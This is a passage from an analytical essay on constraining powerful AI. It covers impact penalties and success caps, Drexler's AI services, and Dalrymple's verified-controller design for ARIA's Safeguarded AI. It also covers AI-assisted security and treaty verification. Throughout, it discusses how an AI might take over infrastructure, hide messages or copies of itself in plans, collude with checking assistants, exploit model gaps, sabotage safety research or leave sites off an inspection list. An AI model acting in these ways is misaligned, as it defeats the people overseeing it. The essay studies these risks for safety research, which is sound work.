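Suppose the AI has found two plans. Plan A succeeds 98.5% of the time and has small side effects. Plan B succeeds 99.9% of the time because the AI first takes over the region's power grid and communications. Let the penalty for side effects be 0.1 points for A and 1 point for B.

| | Chance of success | Penalty | Score without a cap | Score with a 98% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
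| Plan A | 98.5% | 0.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Plan B | 99.9% | 1.0 | 98.9 | 97.0 |

Without the cap, B wins despite its larger penalty, because its extra certainty is worth 1.4 points. With the cap, both plans get 98 points for success, so A wins because B's penalty is larger. A heavy enough penalty would also make A win without the cap, but someone would have to choose the weight correctly. When both plans reach the cap, A wins at any weight, as long as B's penalty is larger.

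The rule fails if no harmless plan gets close to the cap. If A succeeded only 96.5% of the time, it would score 96.4, which is lower than B's score. The people setting the cap therefore need to know roughly what a harmless plan can achieve, which they may not learn until the AI has searched for one.

A cap can also lower the chance of success. If failure means that everyone dies, choosing A over B lowers the chance of survival by 1.4 percentage points, which is 112 million more expected deaths in a population of eight billion. That seems a very strange thing to do on purpose. The best defence is that B's 99.9% is only the AI's estimate, which probably leaves out much of the danger of letting an AI run the grid. If there were a 2% chance that this went irreversibly wrong in a way the AI's model had missed, B would be worse than A even for someone who cared only about survival.

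Capping the probability of success creates a risk of failure that grows if the task has to be repeated. If ten one-year tasks each have an independent 98% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 82%. So the cap works better for a task that leaves the world safer than for one that somebody has to repeat every year indefinitely.

### Departure from what?

The penalty is a version of an older idea called limited impact. An AI with this limit tries to avoid large side effects of every kind, so its developers don't have to list the bad ones. Victoria Krakovna, who studies side effects at DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that human values are complicated, but a general preference for low impact might be easier to specify and would at least stop an AI from turning everything into paperclips.

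Arbital's *Low impact* gives a simple formal version. Let *o*₀ be the outcome if the AI does nothing, *o*ₖ the outcome if it follows plan *k*, and *d* a measure of the distance between two outcomes. The penalty for plan *k* is then proportional to the expected value of *d*(*o*₀, *o*ₖ). Even if somebody could define *d*, which is already a lot to ask, an AI that wanted to cure cancer with the smallest penalty might do some terrible things:

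- It could kill enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been without the cure.
- It could edit its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing.
- It could decide that the weather is beyond saving. Any action at all will eventually change the position of every air molecule, so it might as well arrange a hurricane where one would be useful.

The last example shows how the penalty can stop working when an AI becomes more capable. A simple system may behave cautiously in tests because it believes that most of its actions leave most of the world untouched. If it later learns enough physics to see that every action affects everything, all its plans may get the same maximum penalty, which then no longer influences its choice among them.

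If only important changes counted as impact, the AI could ignore its incidental effects on the weather. But which changes are important depends on what people value, and the purpose of limiting impact was to avoid that question. The AI also has to ignore some intended consequences of success, such as people noticing that their cars are pink. If it ignores all consequences of success, it may use pink nanomachines that keep copying themselves after the cars are finished.

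Arbital's formula works particularly badly for a pivotal task, because saving a world that would otherwise have been destroyed is an enormous departure from what would have happened. An AI trying to keep its impact low would therefore have a reason to save the world ineffectively.

Dalrymple avoids this by measuring departures from a world in which *no* powerful AI acts, including a rival's. Stopping a rival's AI brings the actual world closer to that one, so the penalty doesn't discourage it. This comparison also addresses a puzzle that Arbital credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. If two AIs have the same job and each would finish it if the other stopped, each seems to have had almost no impact, because the job would have been done anyway. In Dalrymple's comparison neither AI acts, so both are responsible for the whole change.

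However, the comparison world is imaginary, so nobody can observe it. The further the real world moves from it, the less anyone can say about what it would look like. A short deadline helps because small differences have less time to grow. Still, one reader asked Dalrymple how he would define "divergence", and his published rules don't give a formula.

Other researchers have tried to measure something more manageable than physical change. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* describes a method called attainable utility preservation. The developers choose some extra goals, and the AI is penalized whenever an action changes its ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing. Taking over a power grid would greatly increase its ability to achieve many goals, so plan B should get a large penalty, while a butterfly's effect on the weather should hardly count. The developers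 still have to choose the extra goals, and they hope that preserving the AI's ability to achieve them also protects what people care about.

An imperfect measure of impact could still be useful as an alarm. The AI would list the largest expected effects of a plan, and its operators would decide which were acceptable. Arbital notes that this works only if the list reliably includes every large effect. This is much more realistic than asking the AI to minimise its impact, since people already review plans for bridges and power stations similarly.

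### Deep uncertainty about people

The penalty gives an AI a reason to control people so that they behave as they would have without the AI. Dalrymple's last rule is meant to remove this reason by using infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory in which an AI considers a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. An AI that reasons this way about people doesn't settle on particular odds for what they will decide.

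For example, an AI replacing a town's water pipes might predict that, without any AI, the town council would have voted against a new road. If its work might change the vote, the AI can reduce its penalty by ensuring that the council votes no. But if it has to allow for the council voting either way, forcing a "no" is a departure whenever the council would have voted yes, so leaving the council alone keeps the worst case smaller.

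The same uncertainty makes it harder to reach the 98%. If people might do anything, some might dig up the new pipes, and a plan that works whatever they do would have to stop them. The reader who asked about divergence also asked how the AI could leave people alone and still accomplish its goals. Another reader suggested that the AI might not need to influence anybody, because governments would already have agreed to follow its plans. That helps with cooperative governments, but a plan for ending the acute risk period also has to work against people who don't cooperate.

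Dalrymple admits that somebody could deliberately remove the uncertainty and give the AI a detailed model of how people respond to language. Its plans might then include propaganda. He treats this as misuse, which governments would have to prevent by controlling who has enough computing power to run such a system. Another commenter said the mathematics behind the rule seemed unfinished, and Dalrymple agreed.

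### Many specialised services

All these limits are meant to restrain one very capable system. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks nobody needs to build such a system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of AI systems that each do a particular kind of job. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could, because one of the services would be developing new ones.

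Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces another text, and stops. It might translate better if it knew a lot about psychology, history and engineering, but this knowledge wouldn't give it plans of its own. Training it to translate well and efficiently would also discourage it from computing anything that didn't improve the translation. So Drexler would limit what each system works towards, but mostly not what it knows. This is nearly the opposite of barring an AI from modelling people, which restricts its knowledge.

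Drexler also separates developing AI from using it. A system that designs aircraft doesn't need the ability to build better AI systems, and its developers can test a stable product thoroughly before they release it. For a large project, some AI services could suggest designs and list their costs and risks, others could criticise the designs, and people would choose among them. The services' developers would optimise the advice for how well each option would work, not for whether the client accepts it. Drexler expects people to hand quick tactical decisions to AI because speed matters in markets and on battlefields. They have less reason to hand over strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and there is more time.

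Drexler thinks that AI security services could safely constrain later AGI agents, even superintelligent ones. If he is right, the acute risk period could end without anyone having to trust a single powerful agent. But he acknowledges that the same services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also thinks researchers need to study how to keep a group of services from behaving like an agent. A single translation task may end when the text is finished, but a system that assigns work to a thousand services for several years has a much larger task.

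Drexler argued that general-purpose agents offered no compelling value beyond what services could provide. Developers have still built general language models and trained them to act as agents, presumably because customers find it convenient to have one system do many jobs. This is evidence against his account of what people would want, but it doesn't show that such agents are safer or that specialised services wouldn't work.

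## A worked design: plans checked against a model of the world

Dalrymple then answered his own question with a design for a whole system, probably the most detailed anyone has proposed for running a pivotal process. He described a first draft in December 2022, writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The design later became Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

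The design separates learning about the world, planning, and acting. A model of the world and a list of rules are easier for people to read than a complicated plan, so people check the model and the rules, and a machine checks the plan against both. Dalrymple didn't think this separation had to make an AI less capable. His example was MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans its moves with a separate model of the game, and he thought it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. (People can't read MuZero's model, so the example supports only half of the idea.)

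Suppose a town wants a new controller to decide how hard to pump water into the tower that feeds its houses, and how much chlorine to add. Dalrymple gives clean water as an example of a bounded task, but this town and its numbers are invented.

### Writing the model and the rules

AI assistants of roughly human ability first turn scientific papers, engineering drawings and measurements into a formal model of the water system. The model covers how fast the pumps fill the tower, how chlorine breaks down in the pipes, and how many people fall ill if there is too little chlorine. Human experts review every change to the model, as programmers review each other's code. The software records who approved what and where the experts disagree.

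The town may have good records of pump failures, but nobody can assign reliable probabilities to how much water people will use in the next heatwave. Dalrymple therefore wants to represent this uncertainty with a set of models, as in infra-Bayesianism. A controller has to be acceptable in every model in the set.

Next, the stakeholders agree on a formal specification, which states mathematically what the controller must and must not bring about. For the town, it might require that the tower never run dry, that chlorine stay within the limits set by health officials, and that every home get a minimum amount of water each day. Other AI assistants look for futures that satisfy all the rules but that people would hate. An assistant might find that a controller could keep the tower full by cutting off the hospital, and the townspeople would then add a rule against that.

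*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the document that set out ARIA's programme, gives a sample rule. There must be less than a one in ten thousand chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The comparison assumes the same circumstances in both cases, so a flood that would have cut off the water anyway doesn't count against the controller. As written, the rule sets the same limit for harming one person as for harming a thousand. A real specification would need much stricter limits for the larger harms.

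### Finding a controller and proving it safe

A powerful AI, perhaps far more capable than people, now searches for a controller on isolated computers running formally verified software. *A list of core AI safety problems* adds several precautions. The operators limit the complexity of the plans they take out, so that the AI has no room to hide a message or a copy of itself in them. They also restrict physical access to the machines, which erase themselves if somebody breaks into the data centre.

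The AI has to deliver a controller, which can be a much smaller neural network than the AI itself, and a certificate that the controller obeys the rules. A certificate can be very hard to find, but a simple program can check it.

Suppose the tower holds ten units of water and starts with five. With the proposed controller, a good hour adds one unit unless the tower is full, and a bad hour removes one. According to the town's model, the chance of a bad hour is at most 10%, whatever happened in earlier hours. To show that the tower is unlikely to run dry, the AI supplies a danger score for each water level. An empty tower scores 1, a tower with one unit scores 1/9, and each further unit divides the score by nine.

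The checker has to confirm that the average score doesn't rise from one hour to the next. For example, the score at two units is 1/81. In the worst case, the number of units has a 10% chance of falling to one, which scores 1/9, and a 90% chance of rising to three, which scores 1/729. The average is 0.1 × 1/9 + 0.9 × 1/729, which is exactly 1/81. The same calculation works at every level except the top one.

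An empty tower scores 1 and the average score can't rise, so the chance of running dry is at most the starting score. With five units, that bound is 1 in 59,049, well within the limit of 1 in 10,000. With four, it would be 1 in 6,561, and the checker would reject the plan.

A full tower is slightly different because its level can fall but can't rise. This means its average score can go up by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour, and the certificate has to add this amount for every hour of operation. The addition is negligible over a week, but after about forty years it would use up the rest of the allowance, so a proof like this one applies only for a stated length of time.

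Real certificates would be far more complicated, and some would contain neural networks, but the work is divided the same way. The powerful AI does the difficult search, and a small checker, which people have verified in a language such as Lean, decides whether the result is valid. If the AI finds no valid certificate, its controller never leaves the isolated computers.

### Running it for a limited time

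Once a controller has a certificate, the people involved still have to decide whether to use it, perhaps by a weighted majority vote. They first receive reports on what the controller would do and what would happen without it. If they approve, it runs until a timer stops it, and they can change the rules before the next run.

Dalrymple also describes a safeguard that operates while the system is running. Before each action, a fast verifier checks that a simple backup controller could return the system to safety afterwards. The town's backup might run the pumps at full power and add a fixed dose of chlorine. If the main controller is about to turn the pumps off for an hour to save electricity, the verifier first checks that the backup could refill the tower in time. If the verifier can't confirm this quickly enough, the backup takes over.

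Another program checks for signs that the model is wrong. In the town's model, the chance that the next three hours are all bad is at most one in a thousand, so if the tower's first three hours were all bad, the program would alert the engineers while two units of water were left.

A controller for ending the acute risk period would follow the same steps, but its model would cover much more of the world. In Dalrymple's draft, a top-level controller makes broad decisions and assigns specific jobs to narrow AI agents that run for only a short time.

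### Safety without all human values

Dalrymple's design doesn't need an AI that shares all human values. It depends on what he calls the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). The hypothesis is that people can find a set of rules that they understand, that would very probably keep humanity alive if nobody broke them, and that can be kept using existing science. A rule against all harm would fail the last condition, because nobody could keep it.

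*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, reports his analogy with loud music. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect people's hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. Similarly, he thinks people can protect humanity without knowing what makes a good life. The rules have to demand more than "don't kill everyone" but can demand far less than everything people would endorse on reflection.

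Dalrymple hopes to build many of the rules on boundaries, an idea that Critch and another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, had been trying to define mathematically. A person's skin is a boundary, and so is a country's border. The AI would have to respect such boundaries but wouldn't need to know what people want to do inside them. Kolly and Segerie report that such rules could help prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the body's boundary.

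This is harder than it sounds. The water supply controller adds chlorine to drinking water, so it puts a chemical into people's bodies every day. A strict rule about boundaries would forbid that, and a loose one might permit a poison. People would have to write an exception for chlorine and set a safe dose. They have long experience with chlorine but would have none with many of the things a powerful AI might propose.

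How much the rules must cover also depends on how long they have to last. Kolly and Segerie say Dalrymple is optimistic about finding rules that keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody finds a better solution. They think relying on such rules for decades could be risky, yet Dalrymple's first draft suggested that the top-level controller might run for decades. The hypothesis is much easier to believe for a few weeks than for decades, because people could forget to forbid something that does little harm in a month but is disastrous over thirty years.

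### What people would have to trust

Dalrymple's design relies on proofs nearly everywhere, though he doesn't want to depend on a general theory of trained networks or on reading what is inside them. These are compatible because the certificate covers only one controller, in one set of models, for a limited time, and the design doesn't require a proof that the powerful AI is safe. A program checking the certificate may have to use every number in the controller's network, but it treats the network as a mathematical function, so the check doesn't depend on what the numbers mean.

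People still have to trust the checker, the isolation, the model and the specification. The checker is the easiest to trust because it can be small. There is some evidence that the isolation could hold. HACMS, a project run by the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified key software on real machines, including a helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attempts to break in. But Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 revision of the programme's plan, that the effort needed for such proofs has scaled poorly with system size. A data centre running a superhuman AI would be a much larger system than a helicopter's computers.

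The model and the specification need the most trust, because no proof can show that the model matches the real world or that the specification forbids the right things. AI assistants would write much of both. If they colluded with the powerful AI, they could leave a gap in the model for it to exploit. Dalrymple is convinced by Drexler's argument that developers can make collusion very unlikely, but he thinks this requires careful design and many different systems. If only two superintelligent AIs check each other, he expects collusion to become almost certain as they grow more capable. Ammann's list of open questions includes how far the approach depends on AI agents being aligned and reliable.

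Dalrymple claims in the first draft that if any of its main hypotheses is false, people will find out before they use the system, so the project will fail without causing a catastrophe. This is true if the problem is that nobody can find a certificate. The claim is less convincing for the model and the specification, because a controller can have a valid certificate even when the model it was checked against leaves out something important.

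*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a later version of the programme's plan, also relaxed the requirement for proof. It allowed AI systems that estimate the chance of harm, with a guarantee only that the estimates become correct in the long run, provided that training includes deliberate attempts to find errors. Such estimates are probably much easier to get than proofs. But a long-run guarantee doesn't show how wrong an estimate is when people have to decide, whereas the danger score in the water example does.

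### Too many states to check

The most common technical objection is that the world has too many possible states. A water system with fifty pumps, tanks and valves, each with ten possible states, has 10⁵⁰ combinations, and a model of the whole economy would have far more. One reader of *A list of core AI safety problems* argued that the checker would either run out of time before covering every state or have to use a simplified model.

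Dalrymple agreed that the model must simplify, but he thinks it can do so without making false claims. In the water example, a real tower can hold any amount of water, and the certificate divides the amounts into a few levels. If the checker assumes the worst about everything within a level, the limit it proves is still true. The only risk is that the limit is too pessimistic and the checker rejects a safe controller.

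Dalrymple doesn't expect existing methods to scale well. Kolly and Segerie describe rapid progress, from verifying networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 to about a million in 2022, but they say that methods for checking AI agents that act over time worked only in simple environments. Dalrymple hopes that AI will get much better at finding certificates and that people can build large models out of small ones, so that nobody has to check every combination at once. He considers building models this way the hard part of the whole plan. He has a research programme aimed at the objection, but he doesn't really have an answer to it yet.

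### What the model leaves out

Suppose a storm floods the town's pumping station. Every hour is now bad, and the tower is empty after five hours. According to the certificate, the chance of this was below 1 in 59,000. The proof is correct, but it relies on the model's assumption that the chance of a bad hour never exceeds 10%, whatever happened before, and that assumption is false after a flood.

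Dalrymple once raised this kind of objection himself. He criticised Stuart Russell's proposals for provably beneficial AI because a proof about a model isn't a proof about the world, but he came to think that people could build good enough models. Using a set of models is supposed to answer the objection. The town doesn't have to know the odds of a flood as long as at least one model in the set includes one, because the controller must be acceptable in every model.

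That works only for floods somebody has thought of. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that the method doesn't deal with unknown unknowns. Adding more models doesn't always help, because no controller can pass if the set includes every conceivable disaster. But if the set leaves out too many, the certificates mean little. One reader who tried to restate the plan thought that much of the work was getting this balance right, and that a small example should show it could be done.

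The problem is worse when the AI that searches for plans is very capable. It may notice an error in the model and find a plan that works in the real world by exploiting it. Dalrymple expects few such errors, because he thinks the open questions in physics are mostly ones that existing data can't settle, even for a very intelligent AI. Kolly and Segerie add that the model can leave out exotic physics, since a cautious controller would avoid dangerous physics experiments anyway. These arguments are more reassuring about physics and chemistry than about biology and human society, where people regularly discover that their models were wrong.

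### Persuasion

Another reader gave the example of a catastrophe in which AI-powered propaganda leaves everybody "effectively insane". A specification would have to forbid this, but formally distinguishing harmful persuasion from a good argument is very difficult. The reader thought it might first require solving much of philosophy.

Dalrymple's main reply is that the powerful AI gets no chance to talk its operators into bad rules. It can argue only that a given controller meets a given specification in a given model, and the checker judges that argument. All discussion of what people ought to want happens earlier, with AI assistants no smarter than people.

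This protects the people writing the specification, but it doesn't define harmful persuasion for anyone else. A water controller that only opens valves can't persuade anyone. If the town also lets it send messages asking people to use less water, somebody has to decide which messages are acceptable, and that can't be derived from physics. Dalrymple expects the search to avoid propaganda because plans are penalised for departing from the normal course of events and because human behaviour is uncertain. It seems safer to use the design only for controllers that don't need to communicate with the public, but that rules out a good part of what a pivotal process might involve.

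### What it would cost

Kolly and Segerie describe the world model as potentially one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history, though Dalrymple thinks it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie expect that the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year during the work. The plan also needs AI assistants that are close to AGI, so it would have to succeed shortly before someone could build a dangerous system without following it.

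A later reviewer of the plan found the comparison with the collider very implausible. The reviewer also doubted that anyone could use the method to build and run a factory that makes robots and prove it safe, and thought AI had to be able to do at least that much to be useful. Two years after the explanation appeared, Segerie complained that nobody had built a small working prototype. He had hoped for a video game with an infra-Bayesian model, an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario". Someone who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year replied that neither they nor Vanessa Kosoy, who helped invent the theory, had any idea what that could mean. If specialists disagree about what a toy version would be, it will be difficult to find enough experts to check a model of the world.

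Dalrymple argues that AI that comes with proofs could run electricity grids or plan clinical trials, where unproven AI isn't trustworthy enough, and that this income would cover some of the cost of delay. In his 2024 plan, he uses a simple game to show when two rivals would accept the remaining cost. Each chooses either the safe design or mainstream AI. Winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1 if there is no accident, and an accident is worth 0 to everyone. The table gives one player's expected value.

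| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The figures assume that ending the acute risk period safely takes ten years, and that the safe design earns about 17% of the value of unrestricted AI during that time. A player does better with the safe design if the rival also chooses it, and better with mainstream AI if the rival doesn't. So once both have adopted the safe design, neither has a reason to abandon it. On these numbers, a player should choose the safe design only if the rival is more than about 57% likely to do the same.

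The conclusion depends heavily on the risk of an accident, which Dalrymple sets at 50% for mainstream AI and 0.6% for the safe design. He chose 50% to represent the least possible confidence either way, so it isn't really an estimate. With his other numbers unchanged, cooperation stops being stable when the risk from mainstream AI falls below about 34%. At 10%, mainstream AI would be worth 0.89 against a careful rival, and each side would be tempted to cheat. This argument therefore won't persuade the governments and companies that most need persuading, which are those that think AI is fairly safe.

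### The Nash bargain

Even people who want the same safe system may disagree about what it should do. *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes to settle this with a Nash bargain, a method from game theory. The method measures how much each person would gain from a plan compared with what they could expect without an agreement, then picks the plan for which the product of these gains is largest. This favours plans in which nobody's gain is close to zero.

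Dalrymple starts from a random dictator, a lottery in which one person, chosen by chance, decides everything. Suppose the town's households and farmers disagree about water. The households' favourite plan is worth 10 to them and 2 to the farmers, and the farmers' favourite is the reverse. An even lottery between these plans is worth 6 to each side. A compromise worth 8 to both gives each side a gain of 2 over the lottery, and the product of the gains is 4. A compromise worth 9 to the households and 6.5 to the farmers gives gains of 3 and 0.5, with a product of 1.5. The first compromise wins because its product is larger.

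This seems fair as long as people mainly want things for themselves. Thomas Cederborg objected that it goes badly wrong when somebody wants others to suffer, a weakness he also found in a proposal for a sovereign AI. Some people believe that heretics deserve eternal torture, and a powerful AI would be able to torture them very effectively.

Suppose there are a thousand people, and one of them, a fanatic, wants the AI to inflict a million units of suffering on each of the others. Nobody else wants to hurt anyone. Under the lottery, each of the others has a one-in-a-thousand chance of suffering a million units, or 1,000 units on average. If nothing else is at stake, no plan can reduce that average without leaving the fanatic worse off than the lottery would, which the bargain doesn't allow. So the others might have to accept 1,000 units each with certainty. If the AI could inflict a billion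 units, that would rise to a million units each. The fanatic's bargaining power grows with the AI's ability to hurt people.

The bargain could start from a world in which the AI does nothing. The fanatic could then no longer threaten anyone with the AI, but he could still veto a plan that gives heretics clean water, because he thinks a world in which heretics are better off is worse. Cederborg makes this point about improvements that nobody objects to in general. If every person is a heretic to some group of fanatics, almost nothing counts as such an improvement.

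A better repair would put some protections outside the bargain, so that no stakeholder could ask for torture even as dictator. The rules about boundaries might do this. But then somebody would have to choose those protections without using the bargain, and have the authority to make everyone accept them. Ammann's 2026 plan still treats how to combine people's preferences fairly as an open research problem.

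### What ARIA built and dropped

ARIA published Dalrymple's plan in early 2024. It called for mathematical tools, machine learning that could use them, and demonstrations in industry. The goal was to show, by the end of the programme, that AI with proofs attached could outperform existing methods in at least one real field, and so persuade the world that this was a practical way to develop AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a related paper, has seventeen authors, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

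The mathematical work went ahead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, many of them about combining different kinds of models in one language. Nine teams began work on applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of these teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply and built mathematical models of how supply chains operate.

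The machine-learning part ended before its main phase began. ARIA (2025) had invited organisations to apply by 1 October for a single grant of £18 million. In ARIA's November interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said AI was improving faster than he had expected, so he thought companies would soon develop most of the necessary abilities anyway. He had told colleagues that he would probably reject every application, and one suggested stopping the competition at once. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools.

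It then cancelled the next round of industrial applications, but let the teams already at work finish. The cancelled round would have shown companies a way to offer powerful AI through a system of checks, instead of as a chatbot that anybody can use for anything. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says events disproved the hope that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. Her revised plan of May 2026 says that an international agreement to use powerful AI only through verified checks is now less likely to come in time. In Dalrymple's game, this means that neither player now has much reason to expect the other to choose the safe design. The programme, due to end in late 2027, therefore aims to make society harder to damage, starting with computer security.

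ARIA is now supporting eight security projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. Its account of the programme describes no case yet in which an AI found a controller, a checker certified it against a model of the world, and somebody used it to run a real system. This is weak evidence at most against the design, because ARIA cancelled the parts of the programme that would have tested it most directly. The design's central hypotheses are still nearly as untested as they were in 2022.

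Ammann still lists water systems as a possible application. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that water systems and power grids now use in place of dedicated wires. The firewall could keep an intruder from taking over the town's pumps, but nobody would yet have proved anything about the controller that runs them.

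## Which jobs constrained systems could do

A verified firewall wouldn't end the acute risk period, but it is a job with a clear result that people can check. Several such jobs together might end the period, as a pivotal act is supposed to. Four candidates are securing the world's software, verifying an international agreement, automating alignment research, and making people more intelligent. For each, we need to ask whether it would end the danger alone or only as part of a process, what capability it needs, whether people can check the results without trusting the system, and who has to consent.

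### Safety work against growing capability

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the general case for using AI this way in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help people build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. In the other, AI systems that people can already use safely do safety work, which makes it safe to use somewhat stronger systems that can do more of it. Safety work here means making AI safe, measuring how dangerous it is, and holding back its development when necessary.

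For success, he says, the safety loop must either outpace the capability loop or restrain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's best AI has a capability of 100 and the company could safely handle 120. If capability grows by 4% a month and the safe limit by 2%, capability passes the limit after about nine months. If AI help doubles both rates, capability passes the limit after about five. AI therefore has to speed up safety research more than it speeds up capability research, or somebody has to slow capability research down.

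One commenter objected that each company has its own capability and safe limit, and that humanity's survival depends on all of the companies. Carlsmith replied that he had simplified on purpose. But the objection matters a lot for the acute risk period, because the least careful company may not use its AI for safety at all.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. This requires less than a weak pivotal act does, because the AI only has to help a lot, and better countermeasures make the sweet spot larger. Carlsmith thinks the world could become safe through many small improvements, a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". If people can slow AI down only for a limited time, he suggests doing so in the sweet spot, when AI can make good use of the time. He also understands why people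 distrust a plan to race ahead until AI is almost too dangerous and only then slow down.

He isn't sure that the sweet spot exists or that it would last. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic, in the November 2026 revision of its share-sale filing, warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If that happens, the sweet spot could end within months.

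The most serious objections concern the AI doing the work. People may be unable to judge whether its safety work is good. An AI that wants power may sabotage safety research while doing other research properly. And an AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over, so people would have to align it before they could use it. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who call this an "ordering error".

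Carlsmith also has more practical worries. AI may learn to automate capability research long before it can help with safety, leaving too little time, or companies may not spend enough on safety. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggested that the first problem may be unavoidable, because developers can measure capability by how much money an AI earns and try again after a failure, but have to judge alignment by fallible human opinion and may get only one try. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible.

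In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith says that he works at Anthropic and speaks only for himself. His employer is relevant because AI companies stand to gain from the idea that more AI is part of the answer.

### Securing software and infrastructure

For this job, people give the AI existing software and a statement of what the software must never do. The AI returns a repaired or rewritten program, ideally with a proof that it obeys the statement. For example, engineers could require that a program for opening pictures sent by strangers always finishes within a second and never touches another program's memory, whatever picture file it receives. A proof covers every possible file, not just the ones somebody tested, and a small checker can verify the proof no matter who wrote it.

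Carlsmith thinks that AI could radically improve the security of the world's computers if it could verify enough code. In the past, large systems were too laborious to verify because the work of proving code correct grew too fast with the size of the system. OpenAI's Lean proofs of 2026 suggest that AI could do much of that work, although it is much harder to state precisely how a hospital's billing system should behave than to state a theorem.

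Some companies are starting with the easier part, rewriting old code. Mowshowitz reports that Cisco, which makes network equipment, plans to have two people rewrite 98% of its old code within two years. The project's leader has four weeks and unlimited use of AI to show that he can do it. So far this is only a plan, and the new code won't necessarily be secure.

The need is fairly clear. The same article reports that the AI model GLM 5.3 could compromise the web browser Firefox, and that thieves took billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A week earlier, Mowshowitz's *AI #192* described how security testers had got into Anthropic's internal messages through flaws in other companies' software. Such testers had carried out most of the important break-ins up to then and had done little damage, but Mowshowitz didn't expect that to last. He thinks people should try to verify software,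 but isn't very optimistic about it.

An attacker needs only one way in. If an electricity company depends on 200 programs, and each independently has a 99% chance of containing no serious flaw, the chance that all 200 are sound is about 13%. Proving that half of them are sound raises that chance only to about 37%. Engineers would do better to begin with the programs that isolate the others from each other, so that a flaw in the billing system can't affect the power lines.

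Nor does any proof about a program stop an employee from giving away a password.

The AI would need to be an expert at programming and writing proofs, and very many copies of it would have to run. It wouldn't need to understand people well, but it would need to be good at finding flaws, a skill just as useful to attackers. Its developers would therefore have to control who can use it, even if its own intentions didn't matter.

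Each owner can decide to secure its own systems without waiting for a treaty or asking its rivals, so nobody can make sure that all of them do.

Secure software wouldn't end the acute risk period, because somebody could still train a dangerous AI on perfectly secure computers. It would make it harder to steal trained models and harder for an escaped AI to take over other machines. But it could make a reckless project harder to stop. Carlsmith notes that the milder forms of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction rely on cyberattacks. If those no longer worked, a frightened state would have fewer options short of bombing.

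### Verifying an international agreement

A ban on dangerous training, like the one in MIRI's draft agreement, works only if each country can tell whether the others are obeying it. AI could help by comparing satellite images, electricity records and chip sales to list places for inspectors to visit. At a declared data centre, it could judge from the chips' activity whether the owner was training a new model.

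Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 buildings could hold enough chips to matter and 20 of them hide illegal projects. An AI that recognises 95% of the illegal sites and wrongly flags 1% of the legal ones would flag 19 illegal sites and about 100 legal ones. Fewer than one flag in six would be right. That is accurate enough for choosing which buildings to inspect, since 119 inspections are much easier than 10,000, but far too inaccurate to justify an airstrike.

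Inspectors can check the AI's flags by visiting each flagged site. To check the sites it didn't flag, they would have to visit all of those too, which the AI was supposed to save them from doing. A misaligned AI, or one that a government had tampered with, could leave a site off the list.

A partial remedy is for the governments to secretly set up sites that look illegal and see whether the AI finds them. If it found all 60 of 60 such sites, the statistical rule of three would give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 5% of them. This result would apply only to projects that resemble the staged ones, so it would not deter a country that had a new way of hiding chips.

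Inspections could also leak sensitive information, as the draft *International Agreement* acknowledges, and companies and armies both have secrets to protect. Carlsmith suggests that AI might make inspections both trustworthy and private. For example, an AI inspector could examine a data centre's work on site, report only whether it was allowed, and then be erased. But each government would want to know who had trained the inspector. Two governments could each bring their own inspector and require both to approve, though this would cause more false alarms.

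The draft's preferred long-term solution is a tamper-resistant device on the chip. It would control more precisely what the chip may do, so people could use more chips for harmless work with fewer inspections. Until such devices exist, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips.

Carlsmith also imagines AI systems that negotiate, look for deals that benefit both sides, or design ways to make promises believable. He offers these as possibilities rather than as results. (His list of ways to enforce restraint includes offensive tools against dangerous projects. That would be a different job, and much closer to what Critch objected to.)

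None of this needs a superintelligence, since fairly narrow systems can sort images and records, and much of the draft's inspection scheme would work without AI. That helps because the draft would ban training much stronger models, so inspectors would have to use existing ones.

Verification alone doesn't stop anyone, but an agreement that depended on it could end the acute risk period, at least while the agreement held. Of these jobs, verification also needs the most consent, since the United States, China, most other states, and the chip makers would all have to agree to it.

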